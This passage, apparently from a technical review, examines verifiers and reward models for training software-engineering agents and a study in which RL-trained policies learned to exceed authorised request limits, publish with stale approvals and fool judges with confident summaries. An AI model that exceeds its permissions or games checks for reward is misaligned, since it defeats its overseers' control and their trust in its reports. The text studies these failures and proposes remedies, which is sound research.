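| Succeeds | 0.8 | +0.82 | 0.1 | −1.69 |
| Fails | 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| Fails | 0.2 | −1.15 | 0.7 | +0.24 |

Both verifiers select the run in the top row, so they are equally good for best-of-4. But training uses all four scores. The erratic verifier reinforces both failures, and its strongest effect is to discourage a run that succeeded. Within this group, the good verifier has an AUC of 1, while the erratic one has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

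The experiment doesn't establish that AUC or calibration caused the collapse, because A and B also differed in their training data. Each learned from 20,000 runs, but A's had a 2:1 ratio and came from several policies and collections, while B's had a 1:4 ratio and came only from Claude working on SWE-rebench issues. B may have failed because the policy being trained was a Qwen model, whose runs were unlike any that B had learned from. Training with one verifier that has A's AUC and B's calibration, and with another that has B's AUC and A's calibration, would show which measure matters more.

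### What AUC and calibration can predict

Shum and colleagues give a theoretical argument for each measure. If a failed run scores higher than a successful one, that pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the share of such pairs is 1 − AUC. For the finished SWE-RM on Max's runs, that share is still 23%. But they calculate AUC over all issues together, so most pairs combine runs on different issues, as in the evaluation of Agentic Rubrics. Training compares runs on the same issue, so an AUC calculated separately for each issue would match it better.

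Calibration is useful for training only if the scores also separate good runs from bad ones. A verifier that gives every run a score of 0.6, when 60% of runs succeed, is perfectly calibrated but gives the policy nothing to learn from. SWE-RM argues that a perfectly calibrated verifier gives the same expected update to the policy as true labels would, but this isn't true in general.

Poor calibration is not always harmful either. If a verifier's scores for an issue are all 0.2 too low, GSPO removes the error when it subtracts the average. If they are all half as large as they should be, GSPO removes the error when it divides by the standard deviation. The theoretical argument uses a simpler algorithm without these steps. Under GSPO, the harmful errors are uneven ones, such as overrating runs that end with a confident summary. The level and spread of the scores matter more when the verifier's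 score is added to a test result, because they determine how much weight the score and the test result each have.

Both measures also describe a verifier's performance on a fixed set of runs, whereas training changes the runs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the problem this can cause in medicine and science. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the reward rose sharply during training, but scores from a panel of stronger judges improved much less. In one comparison, the policy trained with this weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, while a policy trained with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Even the stronger verifier was wrong on 15% to 28% of the criteria it newly marked as satisfied, but this share didn't grow during training.

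### Results for selection

The final SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. The table compares it with two earlier verifiers that also read the agent's run, and with tests generated by DeepSWE. Each method chose from the same 32 runs per problem.

| | Context window | Flash: AUC | Flash: solved | Max: AUC | Max: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | – | 51.6% | – | 67.0% |
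| SWE-Gym verifier | 32K | 0.776 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 76K | 0.758 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 66.2% |
| DeepSWE's generated tests | – | – | 54.6% | – | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 256K | 0.783 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 74.6% |

SWE-RM raised Flash's result by 10.4 points and Max's by 7.6, while the other methods added at most 3 points. On Flash's runs, the SWE-Gym verifier had nearly the same AUC as SWE-RM, but using it to select among runs did no better than making a single attempt. This result is the reverse of the one for verifiers A and B, and it confirms that neither AUC nor selection performance can replace the other as a measure.

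SWE-RM's longer context window probably accounts for much of its lead. With a 32K window, Shum and colleagues' verifier reached only 67.4%, two points above the SWE-Gym verifier on Max's runs, compared with a full lead of 9.2 points.

### Results for training

For training, Shum and colleagues combined the verifier's score s with the tests:

R = 1 + s if the patch passes

R = s if it fails

R = s − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish.

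As in SWE-TRACE, the tests separate success from failure and the verifier ranks the runs within each group. The policy was another copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model SWE-RM was built from, with some prior training on agents' runs. It made 16 attempts at each issue.

The policy trained with this combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained with tests alone. A policy trained with SWE-RM alone improved faster at first but ended with a lower score than the one trained with the combined reward. The table gives scores on four other benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line tasks.

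| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

A gain of 3 points on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence on its own, because it amounts to 15 problems with one attempt at each. The combined reward's first place on all five benchmarks is more convincing. SWE-RM alone also did about as well as the tests, which matters for projects whose tests are missing or unreliable, but it still needed tests to label its own training data.

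The last row shows a third model, separate from verifier B and trained on only 5,000 of Claude's runs. Its result shows how much damage a poor verifier can do, but again does not show that calibration caused the damage.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of context. SWE-RM and the earlier verifiers all receive the issue, the code that the agent opened and the results of its commands. Shum and colleagues did not train a version without the issue, or test whether replacing the issue with another from the same repository lowers a run's score. The gains provide evidence at level 3 by showing that a better verifier can produce a better policy, but they don't show that using the context made the verifier better.

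Later projects have tried other ways to rank runs that tests can't separate. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu and Zhao (2026) use the policy as its own judge. The policy compares the debugging behaviour in pairs of runs with the same test result on the same issue, and these comparisons become a small additional reward that can't rank a failing run above a passing one. Because the method only compares runs on the same issue, it doesn't need scores calibrated across issues. They report consistent gains for two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

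A verifier doesn't have to be better at solving issues than the policy it trains. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a rubric-based reward model solved only 43% of SWE-bench Verified itself, but a policy trained with it improved from 48.0% to 50.6%. The baseline method lowered the same policy to 46.8%, which the paper describes as a normal fluctuation. If a 1.2-point change is normal, the 2.6-point gain is weak evidence that the reward model helped.

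### Should the verifier see the agent's reasoning?

An agent's run contains evidence that is missing from the patch. If the agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and it printed an error before the edit and the right result afterwards, the patch probably works. But the run also contains the agent's commentary, and an agent can be confident about a wrong patch.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers on different parts of their agent's runs to measure how much each part contributes. The agent made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. These verifiers also answer YES or NO. The middle row apparently leaves out only the agent's thoughts, the text in which it explains what it is doing.

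| What the verifier reads | Accuracy on single runs | Solved with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run and patch | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Run without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Giving the verifier the run as well as the patch solved another 5.2% of the problems. This is more direct evidence for the value of context than anything in the SWE-RM experiments, because the runs being judged were the same and only the verifier's input changed.

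Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts. This fits the accuracy on single runs, where removing the thoughts eliminated 3.0 of the 3.8 points that the run had added, but it fits the selection results less well, where the loss was only 1.4 of 5.2 points. The commands and their outputs seem to matter more for choosing a patch.

The thoughts were useful on average, but they can mislead the verifier. In one run on SymPy, a mathematics library, the verifier accepted a wrong patch. The two passages that received the most attention were the agent's claims of success, including "Great! The fix works." This example is only suggestive, because attention is a poor guide to what a model uses. Deleting those passages and scoring the run again would show whether they changed the verdict.

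Jain and colleagues' remedy was to keep the whole run and add tests, which the agent's commentary can't influence. Their method discards all but the runs with the highest verifier scores, then ranks the rest by

number of generated tests passed + s.

Since the verifier's score s is at most 1, it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. Ties are common because, on most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. Selection solved 43.7% of problems with tests alone, 42.8% with the verifier alone and 51.0% with both. Perfect selection would have solved 64.4%.

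Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *SWE-World*, arguing that a YES or NO verdict on a whole run is hard to interpret and can be unreliable when the run is long and noisy. Their reward model instead evaluates the final patch by predicting a report of which tests would pass, without running them, and then gives a reward of 0 or 1. Using this model to choose among eight attempts raised their policy's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%.

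That gain doesn't settle the dispute, because the reward model also receives the tests themselves and a correct reference patch, neither of which would exist for a new issue. A verifier with that much information has little need for the agent's reasoning. The judge in Agentic Rubrics isn't given the reasoning either, and Raghavendra and colleagues warn that verifiers that don't run code can respond to style instead of correctness. Patches have style too, so hiding the agent's run removes only some of the stylistic cues.

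The agent's thoughts are a bigger risk in training than in selection because the policy learns from the scores in training. If confident summaries earn more reward, the policy will write more of them, whereas misleading summaries in selection are accidental. Shum and colleagues' combined reward limits this effect, but when all 16 attempts at an issue fail, training may still reinforce the most persuasive one.

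A sensible compromise for training would be to give the verifier the commands and outputs but not the thoughts. In the R2E-Gym experiment, that would have lowered the selection score by only 1.4 points. However, a policy could still learn to fool the verifier by writing scripts that print "all tests passed".

### RewardBench 2 and the policy's own model family

The difference between selection and training also appears outside code. Malik and colleagues tested how well general reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predict their performance in both uses.

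In the selection test, 113 reward models chose among 16 responses to prompts on mathematics, code, factual questions and other tasks. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote the responses. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

They used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The table shows five of the reward models. The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so their values are comparable only within a column.

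| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the top row had the highest benchmark score and made the best selections, but PPO with it hardly improved the policy. The reward model in the fourth row scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, yet it produced one of the best policies. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor training results. But among reward models from the policy's own family with suitable data, those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all led to nearly the same result, between 59.5 and 60.7.

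Having a reward model from the same line of models as the policy mattered more. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a base model, but different developers trained them further. That difference was enough to remove most of the benefit, and changing the KL penalty didn't restore it. Training the reward model on preference data with prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt, though less. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

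They don't establish why the match matters. One plausible reason is that best-of-16 only chooses among responses the original policy would write, while PPO moves the policy towards responses that may be unlike those the reward model was trained on. Verifier B may have failed for a similar reason, since it was trained only on Claude's runs and then used to score a Qwen policy.

The "Ties" section of RewardBench 2 tests a property that matters for training. Its prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the differences among the correct answers. A model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" could still select a correct answer every time, but a policy trained on its scores would learn to say "red".

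Scores on Ties and "Focus" were less closely related to best-of-16 results than scores on most other sections. The wrong responses in Focus answer a slightly different prompt, so it comes closest to testing whether a reward model uses the prompt. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the best-of-16 tasks directly measured the skills these two sections test. In best-of-16, all the candidates are attempts at the same prompt and few are likely to be off topic, so a reward model can select well without having to detect off-topic responses.

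## What a policy learns when the reward ignores authorisation

A reward can measure an agent's work accurately and still teach it to break the rules, if the reward ignores what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose a user gives an agent a backlog of jobs and permits nine calls to a paid service. An agent that makes 17 calls finishes more jobs, so a reward that counts finished jobs favours it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks with this kind of conflict and trained policies on them.

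In these experiments, a program computes the reward from what the agent did. There is no learned reward model, so errors in one can't cause the bad behaviour that follows.

### The same task under two permissions

There are eight kinds of task. In the API tasks, the agent completes jobs by computing locally or by calling an external service, with a limit on the number of requests. In the Allocation tasks, it spreads resources over several periods within a total limit. In the Validation tasks, it must repair a faulty product and publish a test report without altering the checks or reusing an outdated report.

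The instructions state these rules. Each resource task comes in two versions that differ only in the permitted amount, with the same jobs, tools, deadline and reward. The task reward fails at level 1 by design, because it stays the same when a relevant part of the context changes.

Suppose there are four jobs, worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each takes three requests.

| Jobs completed | Requests | Reward | If 6 requests are allowed | If 12 are allowed |
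|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 6 | 0.7 | Compliant | Compliant |
| 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 9 | 0.6 | Violation, not profitable | Compliant |
| All four | 12 | 1.0 | Profitable violation | Compliant |

A program detects violations from the full history of the run, so switching accounts or obtaining a billing credit doesn't erase a request. It certifies a violation as profitable if the run also earned more than any compliant run could. That maximum can be hard to compute exactly, so for some tasks Shen uses the maximum of an easier problem, for instance one in which no job has to wait for another. Every compliant run is also possible in the easier problem, so this bound is never too low and the program never wrongly certifies a violation as profitable. If the bound is too high, the program misses some profitable violations.

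The construction also ensures that a compliant solution exists. It follows *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, in which Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) solve a mathematical problem first and then have a language model build a scenario and tools around it. Before they accept a task, two prepared runs must succeed using the agent's own tools. One must reach the task's minimum goal within the rules, and the other must break a rule and earn more than the upper bound on reward for compliant runs. The agent can therefore always reach the minimum goal within the rules, but it has to give up some reward to do so.

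### More work and more violations

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using GRPO. One policy learned from the task reward alone on a mixture of API and Allocation tasks, and about half of its attempts were at tasks where breaking a rule increased the reward. The table shows results on separate test tasks, with 48 attempts per cell.

| | Verified work, full authorisation | Profitable violations, restricted authorisation |
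|---|---|---|
| API, before training | 0.834 | 12.5% |
| API, after training | 0.990 | 58.3% |
| Allocation, before training | 0.533 | 20.8% |
| Allocation, after training | 0.697 | 37.5% |

A developer who tested only the authorised versions would see a clear improvement. The additional work is real, which distinguishes this result from ordinary reward hacking, but the Validation tasks are closer to it because their reward depends on the published report. After training on them, the policy's actual repair work under the wider permission fell from 0.926 to 0.208, and its violations that raised reward under the restricted permission rose from 1 of 48 attempts to all 48.

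These results are compatible with *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which reports that reinforcement learning with programmed rewards preserved safety on mathematics and coding tasks. Its proof assumes that reward and safety are statistically independent, whereas Shen chose tasks in which breaking a rule raises the reward.

### Lack of skill or a better-paid choice

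In a separate API experiment, the starting model completed 35 of 48 restricted tasks without a violation. After training on the task reward, the policy did so on only 12, although both reached the minimum goal every time. This suggests that the violations after training weren't caused by an inability to plan within a limit or keep count of requests, since the model could usually complete these tasks within the rules before training.

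The kind of violation also changed, with 6 of the 13 runs that had a violation certified as profitable before training and 34 of 36 afterwards. Carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation, because careless overspending should often earn nothing extra, as in the second row of the example. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a more skilful policy also earns more when it goes over the limit by accident.

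In another comparison, the trained model committed violations in 32 of 36 attempts at nine tasks where the starting model had committed none. However, Shen had only four attempts per task from the starting model, which may already have had some chance of committing violations on some of those tasks.

"Preference" here describes only what the policy does. OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Shen's results don't require reward-seeking, because reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more frequent whether or not the policy represents the reward.

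### Why mixing in harmless tasks doesn't solve the problem

Most real training tasks presumably don't reward a violation. Shen therefore compared a policy trained on 25% conflict tasks, which do reward one, with a policy trained only on conflict tasks for the same amount of training. On restricted API tasks, the first policy committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts and the second in 81.3%. The harmless tasks only delayed the shortcut, however, as the first policy's rate rose to 97.9% when its training continued to 128 updates.

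In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour. That addresses the cause, but Shen's result suggests that removing most of these environments may not be enough if training runs long. The lowest share in the comparison was 25%, so it is unknown how small a share would be safe.

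### Putting the violation into the reward

Shen's remedy leaves the instructions and the training algorithm as they were and subtracts a fixed penalty:

R = task reward − λV,

where V is 1 if the run broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise. Authorisation enters through V. In the example, the run that completes all four jobs has V = 1 when 6 requests are allowed and V = 0 when 12 are. Its violation earns 0.3 more than the best compliant run, so any λ above 0.3 makes obeying the better-paid choice.

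The next table compares three policies on the paired API tasks. Shen trained the last one from the starting model, using the penalty throughout.

| | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Restricted: profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Restricted: verified work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Authorised: verified work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

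When the larger allowance applied, the penalised policy exceeded the smaller one but stayed within the larger in 93.8% of attempts, so it hadn't simply become cautious. In one pair of runs on the same task, it made 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the wide one. It did hardly better than the starting model on restricted tasks, but the 0.908 achieved by the policy trained on task reward includes work that policy had no permission to do.

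The penalty was much less effective on a policy that had already learned the shortcut. After further training with the penalty, it still broke the rules in 34 of 48 API attempts, compared with 44 after further training without it. One plausible reason is that if all eight attempts in a GRPO group break a rule, they all lose the same λ, which cancels out. The reward for passing the tests cancels out in the same way in SWE-TRACE when every run passes. At a violation rate of 44 in 48, at least half of the groups would contain no compliant attempt to learn from. Adding a few compliant runs to each group would test this explanation.

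### How far obedience carried over

Shen then tested the policies on rules and tasks they had not trained on. The table shows the share of restricted attempts with any violation. The policies in the first three rows trained on API and Allocation tasks, and those in the last row trained only on Validation tasks.

| New setting | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate request limit for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
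| Rules that change during the task | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Changing rules combined with resource limits | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Allocation tasks | 63% | 74% | 63% |

In the second setting, the agent prepares a release, and the owner then changes the validation rule and the terms of approval. In one such case, both policies did the work correctly, but the policy trained on task reward published with the old approval, while the policy trained with the penalty first obtained a new report and a new approval. This is good evidence that the second policy learned more than to count requests, since nothing in its training involved approvals.

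The benefit shrank as the tasks became more complex or less familiar. In the last row, the penalised policy broke the rules as often as the starting model, though its share of profitable violations was slightly lower (27% against 32%). This result looks like a success in the paper because the paper mostly compares the penalised policy with the one trained on task reward. Each comparison uses only one trained policy of each kind, so the confidence intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between training runs.

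Whether training has the same effect on models larger than 4 billion parameters is untested, but larger models do exceed their authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), four current models did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, on 286 tasks with permissions in ordinary language. More reasoning made practically no difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% against 21.6%), although this is only a correlation. The study doesn't show whether training on task reward caused the behaviour.

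### What changes with a learned reward model

The main warning also applies to learned reward models and verifiers. Making them better at judging the work won't help if they aren't also given a record of the agent's actions and told what it was authorised to do. A judge that reads only a patch, as in Agentic Rubrics, can check whether the patch weakens tests, but it can't tell whether the agent used a password without permission to produce it.

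The success of the penalty carries over less well, because it depends on detecting violations reliably. Suppose a learned judge flags a share t of the runs that break a rule and a share f of those that don't. A violation then costs λt on average and obedience costs λf, so the penalty works only if

λ(t − f) > extra reward from the violation.

If t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, λ has to exceed 0.375 in the example instead of 0.3. If f is larger than t, no penalty is large enough, and raising λ makes matters worse. f was larger than t in *BenchShield* (2026), where a language model looked for reward hacking in 40 runs using the task, the agent's visible actions and the outcome. It flagged 35% of the runs with hacking and 62.5% of those without. The test deliberately withheld the system's own records, which is a reason to give a judge such records as well as the agent's transcript.

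*To Jev or Not to Jev* tested generative judges on web agents' runs, where the judges reached F1 scores of only 27% to 34% at detecting unintended side effects. According to *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. A reward with that bias would encourage the unnecessary calls that a request limit is supposed to prevent.

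### Reward, constraint or both

The alternative to a penalty is a separate constraint. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The policy maximises average reward while keeping average cost below a threshold, and a multiplier λ on the cost rises when the average exceeds the threshold and falls when it doesn't. The paper first states the constraint for every response, then relaxes it to an average because guaranteeing safety for every response is difficult. Because harmless responses have negative costs, a policy can meet the relaxed constraint even if one response seriously violates a permission. For example, nine responses at −1 and one at +5 average −0.4, which satisfies a threshold of zero.

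The two approaches are mathematically close. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with a fixed multiplier λ, the constrained objective is equivalent to a reward of R − λC, where C is the cost. This is Shen's penalty if C is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In practice, the approaches differ in whether a developer sets λ by hand or training adjusts it to meet a target rate of violations.

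Under GRPO, the stage at which the two signals are combined also matters. The table shows how strongly GRPO would reinforce each of four attempts at one task, under a small penalty in the reward and under a large one.

| Attempt | Task reward | Effect with λ = 0.5 | Effect with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 0.7 | +0.90 | +0.59 |
| Compliant | 0.7 | +0.90 | +0.59 |
| Compliant | 0.6 | −0.30 | +0.54 |
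| Violation | 1.0 | −1.51 | −1.73 |

Raising the penalty tenfold discourages the violation only slightly more, but it almost removes the difference between better and worse compliant work. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, which the penalty now dominates. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by normalising reward and cost separately before combining them. They tested this by rewarding short solutions to school mathematics problems, with correctness as a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of the problems with this method, compared with 73.1% when they combined the signals before normalising.

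*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that applying a constraint during training, as Safe RLHF does, doesn't guarantee that the policy will satisfy it afterwards. Software can enforce a simple limit, such as a maximum of nine requests, by refusing the tenth, whatever the policy has learned. Training matters more for rules that software can't easily enforce, such as one that depends on whether an old approval still covers a changed release, but reliable checks are also hardest to write for those rules.

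A reward model should read whatever context determines how good the work is, including the user's request and the project's conventions, because strength in one respect can reasonably make up for weakness in another. Authorisation needs a separate check that also reads the context, programmed where possible, because finishing more jobs doesn't make an unauthorised request acceptable. Developers should report the violation rate separately even if they subtract a penalty from the reward. Otherwise a rising score could mean better work, fewer violations, or more violations that earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty.
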